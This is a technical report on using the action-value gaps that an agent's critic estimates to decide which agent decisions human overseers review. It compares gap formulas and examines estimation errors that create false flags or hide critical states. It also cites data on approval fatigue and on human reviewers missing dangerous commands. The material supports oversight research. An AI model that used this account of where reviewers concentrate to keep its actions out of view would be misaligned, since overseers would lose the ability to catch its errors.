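# Using estimated action-value gaps to decide where human oversight of agents should concentrate

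## What an action-value gap is and why it might guide oversight

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as moving a paddle in a video game, steering a car, or running a command on somebody's computer. In human oversight, people check some of those actions, correct them, or take over. They can rarely check every action, so somebody has to decide which ones to check. One proposal uses estimates that many agents already compute as they learn of how much future reward each available action would bring. An action-value gap is any measure of how far apart these estimates are. The proposal is that a person should look where the gap is large, because the choice of action seems to matter there.

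### Many decisions, few of them important

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee agents learning to play three Atari games. For 4.5 hours, the person watched every frame and blocked any move that would have led to catastrophe. Nobody could do this for the 100 million steps such an agent may need, and the researchers estimated that other Atari games would take years of human time.

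Agents built on language models raise the same difficulty outside games. They act through tool calls, each of which might run some code or send a message. The AI company Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and had its own model, Claude, classify them. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

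Recent work on language-model agents treats human attention as something to ration. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives the agent an interruption budget. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares rules for several purchasing agents that share one simulated person. The rules determine when each agent searches, works or asks, and whose question the person answers. This report uses *review budget* to mean the share of decisions, or the number of interruptions, that people can handle.

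A small oversight budget is useful only if some decisions matter more than others, as they do in Pong, a simple table-tennis game. While the ball is far away, the paddle can go up or down, since there is time to correct a wrong move. When the ball has almost reached the paddle, one wrong move loses the point. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that many tasks are like this. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence, but a car must slow down at once if the vehicle in front of it brakes hard. The second situation is a *critical state*, one in which the choice of action greatly changes the expected outcome.

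*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of action strongly affects the reward for a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each of the 294 states that 70 questions produced, the researchers resampled the agent's next action several times, let the rest of the attempt run without further randomness, and recorded how much the final reward varied. It hardly varied in over half of the states. In about 10%, its standard deviation exceeded 0.4 (the maximum for a reward between 0 and 1 is 0.5). The experiment compared only actions the agent was likely to take, in a task where it can usually search again after a poor search, so the 10% figure may not hold for an agent that can delete files.

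### States, values and critics

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is something it can do there. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

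The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_{1}+\gamma r_{2}+\gamma^{2}r_{3}+\dots \mid s,a\,\right]$$

Here r₁ is the reward immediately after the action, r₂ is the next reward, and so on. The *state value*, V, is the same expectation when the policy also chooses the first action.

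Suppose a won point in Pong gives a reward of 1 and a lost point −1. With the ball almost at the paddle, the action values might be 0.6 for moving up, −0.8 for staying put and −0.9 for moving down. The *spread*, meaning the best value minus the worst, is 1.5. With the ball at the far end they might be 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, a spread of 0.02. The second spread is tiny because Q allows for only one odd move, after which the agent goes back to playing normally and has time to recover. (Other gap formulas compare the best action with the average one, for instance.)

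The agent learns these values with a *critic*, a model that estimates action values from experience and is usually trained by temporal-difference learning. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains the method with a driver who keeps predicting the time left until home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a slow truck, the driver expects another 10. The drive home from the highway exit now looks like 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, 5 more than predicted, and this difference is the temporal-difference error. With a step size of one half, the driver raises the prediction for the highway exit by half the error, from 15 minutes to 17.5.

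The driver learns this while still on the road. Waiting for the final result would have given a better number on that day, since the drive from the exit in fact took 23 minutes, but the correction would have come only at the end. For action values the update has the same form:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The step size is α, the reward just received is r, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

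Two features of this rule matter for oversight. First, the critic corrects one estimate using another, so an error about a late state can carry back to earlier ones. Second, each update uses evidence from the action the agent took. A competent Pong player seldom moves away from an arriving ball, so the critic has little recent experience of that action, even though its value sets the bottom of the spread.

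### What a flag can set in motion

A gap above some threshold raises a flag. What a missed flag or a false flag then costs depends on what the flag triggers.

The estimated action-value gap may trigger a request for approval, and the agent then waits until a person says yes. If the system misses a dangerous action, the action goes ahead, which is worst when nobody can undo it. Claude judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer. False flags delay the agent and wear out the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop reading.

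*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organizers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may refuse more often. Those low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, which means that a false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next real one.

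A *handover* goes further and passes control from the agent to a person or a stronger system. A missed flag leaves the agent on its own in a state it may not be able to handle. Huang and colleagues point out that in a car, it may be too late to recover by the time the passenger notices. A needless handover interrupts an agent that was doing fine and takes the person away from other work. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) considers a single team that watches several drones or self-driving trucks, where each false alarm draws the team's attention away from the other vehicles.

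Flagging errors do less harm when review happens after the fact. Grushin and colleagues describe an analyst who wants to know why a shipment arrived 20 hours late and has a record of thousands or even millions of steps to search. A false flag wastes some of the analyst's time, but a missed one leaves the faulty decision undiscovered, and the agent may well repeat it.

During training, a flag can also prompt the agent to ask for advice. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a driving teacher who warns a student about an obstacle without saying which way to steer. The teacher judges how critical the moment is, whereas an agent that uses its own gap makes that judgment itself and then asks. If it misses a critical moment, it has to learn from its mistake, which does little harm in a simulator but can do serious harm on a road.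 Asking when any action would do uses up a question and teaches the agent almost nothing.

### The case for using the gap

The gap is appealing largely because it is easy to compute. Many training methods already produce a critic, and Huang and colleagues need only its outputs to identify critical states. Their method therefore works on an agent whose inner workings nobody understands, and a system can repeat the calculation at every step.

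The gap also requires no examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues used the person's decisions from those 4.5 hours to train a classifier that took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple. In Road Runner, where they were more varied, it cut deaths about fiftyfold but didn't end them. A low threshold for blocking catches nearly every catastrophe but also blocks harmless moves, and the agent needed enough freedom to learn the game. A gap needs a threshold too, but nobody has to spend hours labeling moves first.

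An accurate action-value gap can also direct reviewers to an error while they can still prevent it. Just before a player loses a point in Pong, the point is often beyond saving, and Saunders and colleagues note that the decisive error may lie hundreds of frames back. An alarm that responds to visible danger would go off too late, whereas an accurate gap would be wide at the earlier error and narrow at the end. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes the same pattern in driving, where all the actions may have similar values once a collision is imminent. That narrow gap is a defect for the paper's purpose, which is finding failures, but it is arguably correct for deciding where to send a reviewer, who couldn't prevent the collision either. Discounting weakens this advantage, though. At γ = 0.99, a point lost 300 frames later keeps only 5% of its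 weight, so the gap at the decisive error may look small.

Some evidence suggests that a signal of this kind can concentrate attention in practice. Grushin and colleagues studied an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider and found 47% of its losses among the 5% of decisions with the smallest safety margins, where the agent could tolerate the fewest random moves. They derived the margins from a measure closely related to the action-value gap: how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst. The experiment involved no human overseer, so it doesn't show whether a person reviewing those decisions would have prevented the losses.

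Not every agent comes with a critic. Group relative policy optimization, a popular way of training language-model agents, scores each complete attempt against other attempts at the same task, so it does not need one. Somebody must build a critic separately for an agent trained this way.

### The question to test

The estimated gap has to be right, the choice has to matter, and the person has to be able to help for a large gap to identify decisions where human attention would improve the outcome.

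An estimated gap can miss critical states or flag harmless ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hasn't learned that stopping at a red light is critical, and another that treats slowing down as critical even with plenty of room ahead. A gap computed from the first car's critic would not flag the red light, while one computed from the second's would prompt constant requests for help. Grushin and colleagues object that measures of this type don't indicate how often either error occurs. They propose replacing the agent's actions with random ones and measuring how much reward it loses.

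Even a perfect estimate might not identify a choice that matters. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* also objects that a state can have a wide gap without being dangerous, since action values are in units of reward. The worst action may also be one the agent would never take. For example, if a car's possible actions include a hard swerve off the road, the gap between the best and worst actions will be wide even on an empty highway.

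The human overseer has to be fast enough and know something the agent doesn't. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the overseer and chose catastrophes that someone with no skill at the game could avert at the last moment. Sometimes a flag should not go to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while an automated classifier stopped 89% of those same commands.

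Most importantly, the agent may already be choosing well. If it makes the right move 999 times in 1,000 in the Pong state with a spread of 1.5, a flawless reviewer would save at most 0.0015 points per review. If another state has two actions only 0.2 apart, but the agent picks the worse one half the time, the same reviewer would save 0.1 points per review. Ranking states by spread would prioritize the first, although reviewing the second is worth more than sixty times as much.

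## Choosing a formula for the gap

The spread is one way to turn a list of action values into a single number. There is no standard formula, and the choice can change which decisions reach a reviewer. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists eight works that summarize an agent through its critical states and notes that they define a critical state differently.

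A small example is enough to compare the main candidate formulas. A warehouse robot carrying a load has three actions in each state, and the action values are its percentage chances of delivering the load. On open floor, the values are 90, 89 and 88 because the robot has room to correct almost any mistake. On a narrow ramp that it has climbed many times, they are 90, 20 and 10 because one action keeps it on the ramp and the other two usually send it over the edge. At a glass door, which its sensors detect poorly, they are 80, 60 and 30. When the robot is already sliding across a wet patch toward a shelf, they are 6, 5 and 4 because its actions no longer make much difference.

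### Four formulas that use action values

The spread, best minus worst, is the oldest of the formulas:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The spread is 2 on the open floor, 80 on the ramp, 50 at the glass door and 2 in the slide. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, trace this measure to Clouse's thesis *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), which used it to measure how confident a learner was in a given state. Torrey and Taylor computed it from the values of a fully trained teacher that could advise a student agent only a limited number of times. They argue that, computed this way, it is a better indicator of a state's importance than of confidence. The difference still matters to anyone who monitors an agent during training, since a half-trained agent may have a narrow spread only because it hasn't yet learned how its actions differ in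 value.

The spread became widely known through HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018 to show people how an agent behaves. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), HIGHLIGHTS goes through simulated runs and keeps a fixed number of states, replacing the one with the narrowest spread whenever it finds a state with a wider spread. HIGHLIGHTS also keeps the moments just before and after each state. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the summary doesn't fill up with similar states. A review queue could make the same comparison, since a robot that passes the glass door forty times a day would otherwise raise forty nearly identical flags.

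A wide spread can also mark an opportunity. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the formula to the maze game Pac-Man. In scenarios where the aim was to eat, the important states were those with Pac-Man right next to the food, because eating it or walking away made a large difference to the score. A missed gain and a loss of the same size produce the same spread, though an overseer may care much more about the loss.

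Huang and colleagues, whose braking car illustrated critical states earlier, subtract the average instead of the worst:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions. The formula gives the robot's average loss from choosing one action at random and then returning to its usual policy. This loss is 1 on the open floor, 50 on the ramp, about 23 at the glass door and 1 in the slide.

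Another option is the value of the best action minus the value of the second best. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, take this formula from a 2020 extension of HIGHLIGHTS by Huber and colleagues. It measures how much value the agent loses by making the smallest mistake available. For the robot, the gaps are 1, 70, 20 and 1.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from the uncertainty in the return, G, which is the total reward the agent ends up with. G varies partly because the agent might take different actions now and partly because of everything that happens afterward. To isolate the first part, they take the total variance and subtract the average variance that remains once the action is fixed:

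$$\mathrm{Var}[G]-\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G\mid a]\big]=\mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Only the variance of the action values remains, so there is no need to estimate the whole distribution of returns, which would be much harder. Karino and colleagues calculate this variance by treating all actions as equally likely. For the robot, this gives variances of 0.7, 1,267, 422 and 0.7 squared points, or standard deviations of 0.8, 36, 21 and 0.8 points.

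Karino and colleagues studied when a learning agent should stop experimenting and take the action it estimates to be best. They used a 121-cell maze with a single gap in a wall of cliffs down the middle. The variance of the agent's estimated action values was highest in the gap, as it should be. Experimenting less in high-variance states cut the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest route from 22,815 to 6,450. So the formula can find the decisive spot in a simple maze from the agent's estimates, although the experiment had no overseer.

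| State | Action values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90, 89, 88 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Practiced ramp | 90, 20, 10 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 1,267 |
| Glass door | 80, 60, 30 | 50 | 23 | 20 | 422 |
| Already sliding | 6, 5, 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

All four formulas rank the ramp first, the glass door second, and the open floor and the slide joint last. They differ only in how far ahead they put the ramp, whose gap is 1.6 times the glass door's under best minus worst and 3.5 times under best minus second best. The choice of formula may hardly matter to a builder who only needs a ranking and whose agent has a few sensible actions, but it starts to matter when the list of actions changes.

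The tie at the bottom is more troubling. The robot has a 90% chance of success on the open floor and a 6% chance in the slide, yet every formula treats the two alike, because each uses only differences between actions. For some purposes this is intended. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) describes criticality as proportional to the variance of the action values. In its small shooting game, every state before the shot has criticality 1 and every state after it has criticality 0, because the bullet will hit or miss whatever the agent does next. Karino and colleagues found a harmless case in Breakout, a bat-and-ball video game, where one frame scored low because the paddle was already certain to return the ball. A gap formula can't distinguish that frame from the slide. If a person could do something the robot can't, such as warn whoever is standing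 by the shelf, the system needs a second alarm that goes off when the state value is low.

### Low entropy as a substitute

A system without a critic can look at the policy instead. Entropy measures how evenly a policy divides its probability among the actions:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy of an agent's policy in a given state is 0 if the agent always does the same thing there and about 1.10 if it is equally likely to take any of three actions. Huang and colleagues' second definition counts a state as critical if this entropy falls below a threshold, based on the idea that an agent acts decisively only where it has to.

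This works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice of action matters little. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for randomness to the task reward. Suppose the warehouse robot, trained this way, picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/10). Its entropy would be 1.10 on the open floor, 0.01 on the ramp, 0.40 at the glass door and 1.10 in the slide, which ranks the states in the same order as the action values did. A robot trained for reward alone may take its best action every time. Its entropy would then be 0 in all four states, and every state would count as critical, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues point out in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021).

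Even with the bonus for randomness, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable, because a policy can earn the bonus without behaving randomly. Many simulators clip actions to an allowed range. If a car can turn its wheels 30 degrees at most, commands for 35, 50 and 80 degrees all produce the same turn. A policy that spreads its commands over angles above 30 degrees has high entropy but always produces the same turn, so a state where the car must turn hard looks harmless. Action values don't have this problem, because all three commands lead to the same outcome and so have the same value.

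Studies disagree on whether high or low entropy marks a critical state. Shen and colleagues found that the critical states of their web-searching agent had *higher* entropy than the rest. Their resampling measure partly builds in this result, since an agent that always draws the same action scores zero. The agents also differ, as nothing suggests that the search agent learned to act randomly wherever doing so did not reduce its reward. A low-entropy rule borrowed from Huang and colleagues would send reviewers to the wrong half of the search agent's decisions. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), whose method produces no action values, instead uses what it calls negative entropy, but the printed formula is ordinary entropy and the method favors high scores. Anyone who adopts an entropy rule should first check whether high or low entropy marks the critical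 states of their own agent.

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes work that applies a gap formula to the scores a policy network gives each action. These networks usually turn scores into probabilities with a softmax function, so the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A score gap of 7 means that the agent is about 1,100 times as likely to take one action as the other. The agent could prefer one route this strongly even if the other were nearly the same length.

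### When a ruinous action is always available

A disastrous action that is always available, like the car's hard swerve, distorts some formulas more than others. We can see which by giving the warehouse robot a fourth action, dumping its load on the floor. This ends the delivery, so its value is 0 in every state.

| State | Action values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best | Variance |
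|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90, 89, 88, 0 | 90 | 23 | 1 | 1,486 |
| Practiced ramp | 90, 20, 10, 0 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 1,250 |
| Glass door | 80, 60, 30, 0 | 80 | 38 | 20 | 919 |
| Already sliding | 6, 5, 4, 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Best minus worst now equals the value of the best action, so it measures how well the robot is doing. The open floor ties with the ramp. If a penalty also lowered the value of dumping the load to −1,000, the four spreads would be 1,090, 1,090, 1,080 and 1,006, and the formula would barely distinguish the four situations.

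Variance does worse because it ranks the open floor first. One terrible action among three good ones produces more variance than one good action among three bad ones. Best minus average keeps the original order of the top three states, but it raises the open floor's gap from 1 to 23, which may now exceed a threshold it used to fall below.

Best minus second best is unaffected because it doesn't use the worst action's value. However, it fails when two good actions are nearly identical. Suppose the robot could climb the ramp at two slightly different speeds, worth 90 and 89. The gap on the ramp would fall from 70 to 1, the same as on the open floor, even though every other action would still send the robot over the edge. The formula detects states where only one action is good, so it doesn't flag a state with two safe actions and fifty fatal ones.

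Another remedy is to weight each action by the probability that the agent will take it, which turns best minus average into the expected regret. If the robot dumps its load on the open floor once in 10,000 decisions, that action adds only 0.009 to the weighted gap there. The resampling by Shen and colleagues has the same effect, because it leaves out actions that the agent never takes. However, a robot that always takes the action it rates highest has a weighted gap of zero everywhere, even on the ramp. A gap of zero may be right if the worry is ordinary mistakes by a practiced robot, but it is wrong if the worry is a jammed wheel or an attacker who gets the agent to do things it normally wouldn't, because the probabilities describe only the agent's normal behavior.

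A builder can sometimes avoid this problem by blocking an action in software. If the control software prevents the robot from dumping its load outside the unloading bay, the formula can leave out dumping whenever the robot is elsewhere. This is safe only to the extent that the software reliably blocks the action.

### Reward scale, shaping and time steps

The meaning of a gap of 50 depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designers set the reward for a delivery at 1,000 instead of 100, the best behavior stays the same, but the action values and their spread become ten times larger and the variance a hundred times larger. With a threshold of 15, the system flags only the ramp and the glass door on the original scale. On the new scale it flags everything, because even the open floor has a spread of 20.

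Brown and colleagues designed tests of whether a robot shares a person's values. One test presents the robot with critical states and checks whether it picks the right action in each. They considered letting the robot name its own critical states but rejected this as impractical, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behavior and the gap can therefore be arbitrarily large. They computed the states from the person's values instead, but the threshold still needed careful tuning. In random grid worlds, a low threshold made the tests more accurate but required many more questions, and a high one let more misaligned robots pass. Each of Torrey and Taylor's teachers also had its own range of spreads, although the pattern of rises and falls was similar.

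Karino and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by flagging the top 10% of states. In large environments, they recompute the cut-off from the 1,000 most recently visited states. This method is unaffected by reward scale and suits a review budget, but it also flags 10% of states during a quiet shift on the open floor. Amitai and Amir needed to compare two agents, so they rescale each agent's values to make the lowest anywhere 0 and the highest 1. The result depends on those two extreme values. The warehouse values run from 4 to 90, so the ramp's spread of 80 becomes 0.93 after rescaling. A single action worth −1,000 anywhere in the building would reduce it to 0.07.

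Not every change to the reward does damage. Designers often speed up training with *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state s a score Φ(s), such as how close the robot is to its destination, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

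Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, so only the first state's score remains. (The last term vanishes if discounting shrinks it to nothing or if Φ is 0 when the task ends.) The shaped action value is therefore Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action in the state, so the differences between actions don't change. If Φ is 30 on the open floor, the values there become 60, 59 and 58, and the spread is still 2. A cruder bonus that rewards the robot for each step forward without penalizing steps back doesn't cancel, and it can change both the gap and the behavior.

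The length of a time step matters as well. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, consider an agent that holds each action for a short time δt and then chooses again. During that time the action can change the reward collected only by an amount proportional to δt, and it can move the agent only a distance proportional to δt. If the state value changes smoothly from place to place, the action's total effect is proportional to δt too:

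$$Q_{\delta t}(s,a)=V_{\delta t}(s)+O(\delta t)$$

As the time step shrinks, every action value in a state approaches the same number, V, so the gap approaches zero. Tallec and colleagues credit an informal version of this argument to a 1994 paper by Baird.

Suppose an upgrade raises the warehouse robot's decision rate from ten a second to fifty. The spread at the glass door would fall from 50 to roughly 10, and the spread at the ramp from 80 to roughly 16. A threshold of 15 would now miss the door and barely catch the ramp, although the building is no safer. The critic's errors need not shrink along with the gap. Tallec and colleagues warn that if the errors are much larger than the real differences, the critic is likely to get even the order of the actions wrong. In their experiments, standard methods broke down at small time steps.

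Their remedy is to learn the advantage per unit of time, (Q − V)/δt, which approaches a useful value as the step shrinks. At the glass door, a spread of 50 points over a 0.1-second step and a spread of 10 over a 0.02-second step both come to 500 points per second. Their network learns this rescaled quantity directly because dividing an ordinary critic's output by δt afterward would magnify its errors as much as the gap. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same collapse in agents that learn the whole distribution of returns and proposed a similar rescaling.

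The proof assumes smoothness, so it doesn't cover actions that commit the agent all at once, such as firing the bullet in Spielberg and Azaria's game or releasing a load from a crane. These actions keep their gap however short the step. The dilution affects harm that builds up through many small choices, so a robot that drifts toward the glass door over two hundred decisions may never make one with a gap large enough to flag.

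### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering angle or a motor force can take infinitely many values, so there is no finite list of actions to compare. Most earlier methods for summarizing an agent's behavior need such a list, according to *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), which instead compares agents using a divergence-based measure. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the range into discrete steps and applying the usual formula. This is easy for one steering wheel, but a machine with six motors and ten settings per motor has a million combinations in each state.

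Random sampling takes less computation. Karino and colleagues drew 1,000 random actions for each state of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and computed the variance of their values. The critical states they found make sense to a human viewer because the walker had to push off the ground with one leg while swinging the other forward, or it would stumble.

Some formulas work better than others when continuous actions are discretized or sampled. Best minus second best fails because the second-best steering angle on a fine grid is right beside the best one and worth almost the same. Even on the most dangerous bend in the road, the gap would shrink toward zero as the grid became finer. Best minus worst depends on the number of samples, since a larger sample is more likely to include a disastrous action. The average and the variance stabilize as the sample grows, so they are better choices,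 but they still depend on the range sampled. If a builder widens the permitted steering range from 10 to 40 degrees, most of the new samples on a highway will be disastrous, which brings back the problem of a terrible action always being available.

### Multiplying the gap by progress toward the goal

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Know your Trajectory* that the spread misses how committed the agent is to its goal, and they multiply the spread by a factor meant to capture this commitment. They tried several factors, including the policy's decisiveness (one minus its normalized entropy) and the temporal-difference error. The most successful was the state's value divided by the final state's value, a stand-in for closeness to the goal.

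They tested the product by ranking complete runs collected throughout training, both good and bad. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five runs with the highest average spread earned a mean reward of 117, and all reached the 1,000-step limit. When the ranking included the goal factor, the top five earned a mean reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum up to a target height, the improvement was small, from 70.0 steps to 68.8.

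These results show that the product is good at picking out successful runs, which suits Clifford and colleagues' aim of explaining an agent's best behavior but is a different task from picking out decisions for review. The factor also makes the product somewhat less robust than the spread alone, because shaping cancels out of a difference between actions but not out of a ratio of state values. And where the agent loses a point at every step, as in Acrobot, values are more negative far from the goal, so the size of the ratio increases with distance from the goal when it is supposed to decrease.

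For oversight, the larger problem is that the factor lowers the score of an agent in trouble. If a completed delivery is worth 100, the warehouse robot's products are 1.8 on the open floor, 72 on the ramp, 40 at the glass door and 0.12 in the slide. The factor breaks the tie between the open floor and the slide, but it puts the slide lower. Suppose also that the best action is worth 30 points more than the worst in each of two states, with action values of 95, 70 and 65 in the first and 35, 10 and 5 in the second. The products are 28.5 and 10.5, so a reviewer who followed them would go first to the robot that was doing well.

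## Estimation errors that inflate or hide the gap

The warehouse robot's action values were exact, which made the formulas easy to compare, but a real critic only estimates action values. Its errors don't average out, because a gap formula picks the highest estimate and often the lowest. Errors can create a wide gap where the choice hardly matters or hide one where it matters a lot.

### How noise creates a gap

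Suppose a state has two equally good actions, and the critic's estimate of each carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The true spread is 0, but the estimated spread is the distance between the two errors. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2·s, and the absolute value of such a difference averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|e_1-e_2|\,\big]=\sqrt{2}\,s\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 1.13\,s$$

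With more actions, the highest error tends to be higher and the lowest one lower. The quality-control table in Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists the average distance between them as 2.33s for 5 actions and 3.64s for 18, the number of moves on an Atari joystick. Best minus average has half this bias, because the highest and lowest errors are, on average, equally far from zero.

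| When all actions are equally good | 2 actions | 5 actions | 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of best − worst | 1.13s | 2.33s | 3.64s |
| Average estimate of best − average | 0.56s | 1.16s | 1.82s |
| Average estimate of best − second best | 1.13s | 0.67s | 0.47s |
| States with an estimated spread above 3s | 3% | 21% | 80% |

False flags therefore become more common as the number of actions grows. A spread threshold of 3s would flag 3% of the harmless states in a game with two moves and 80% of those in a game with 18. Best minus second best produces fewer false flags as actions are added, because the two highest errors lie closer together in a longer list. Estimation error adds s²(n − 1)/n to the variance of the action values for n actions, which never exceeds s².

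Noise barely changes a gap that is already wide. If the robot's critic has errors of 5 points, the average estimated spread on the open floor is about 8.6 instead of 2, while on the ramp it is still about 80. A builder who reviews only the widest gaps may hardly notice the noise if some real gaps are much larger than the errors, which isn't guaranteed. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that after training on the Atari game Seaquest, the best action was worth only about 0.04 more than the second best on average, while the average state value was about 15, so an error of 0.3% of the state value is as large as that gap.

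The errors of one network are unlikely to be independent, since the same layers produce every action value. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part cancels when one value is subtracted from another, and the average spread shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the figure for 18 actions falls from 3.64s to 1.15s. Errors that move in opposite directions widen the spread instead. A trained critic also gives the same output whenever it sees the same state, so its errors repeat. If they inflate the gap in a harmless corridor, that corridor will be flagged every time the robot drives through it.

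### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Noise also gets into the values during training. Q-learning, a widely used form of temporal-difference learning, updates an action value toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

If several next actions are equally good, the maximum tends to pick one that the critic overrates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for n equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by an average of

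$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With three actions and errors of up to 10 points, the bias is 5 points before discounting. It disappears if the best action is so far ahead that no error can change which action ranks first.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that errors from any source can have this effect, even if they are correlated and average to zero within the state. In Atari games, a standard deep Q-network consistently overestimated how well it would do, sometimes vastly, and in some games its score fell as the overestimation set in.

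An overestimate that is equal for all actions in a state cancels out of the gap, just as potential-based shaping does. But the bias depends on where each action leads. Suppose the robot stands at a junction between two routes, both truly worth 90. One leads to a stretch of floor where three actions are equally good, and the other leads to the ramp, where one action is much better than the others. With errors of up to 10 points, training overrates the first route by about 5 points and the second by nothing, so a gap of about 5 appears between two equal choices. If the floor continues for several steps, each update can add to the overestimate. The same bias can hide a real gap when it raises the worse action's estimate more.

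### Actions that the agent rarely takes

As the Pong example showed, a competent agent gives its critic little evidence about the worst action, so the critic estimates that action's value by extrapolating from other actions and states.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same Atari experience in the same order. One network in each pair chose the moves, and the other only learned from the results. Their values tended to be similar for the moves that the first network rated highest, but were less closely related for other moves. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different moves highest in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. The passive network also played much worse in all but the easiest games, so some of its errors affected play, although many of the differences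 may have been between moves of nearly equal value.

The passive network did relatively better when the active one made more random moves, which put more of the neglected actions into the data. A builder can add random moves in a simulator, but on a real ramp, the builder loses a robot each time the critic learns from a trial of the worst action.

An agent that keeps learning by acting tends to correct its overestimates, because it will probably try an action it overrates and see the result. It has no reason to try an action it underrates, so that error can last unless the agent explores. The errors that remain therefore tend to make estimated gaps too wide. Once learning stops, neither kind of error gets corrected, and overrating a dangerous action can permanently hide a gap.

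More training on the finished agent's own logs may not help. In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained agent and kept training a copy of its network on the frozen agent's play. The copy started out as good as the original but deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. A team that updates its critic every night from a skilled robot's logs could make the critic worse at judging the actions the robot avoids.

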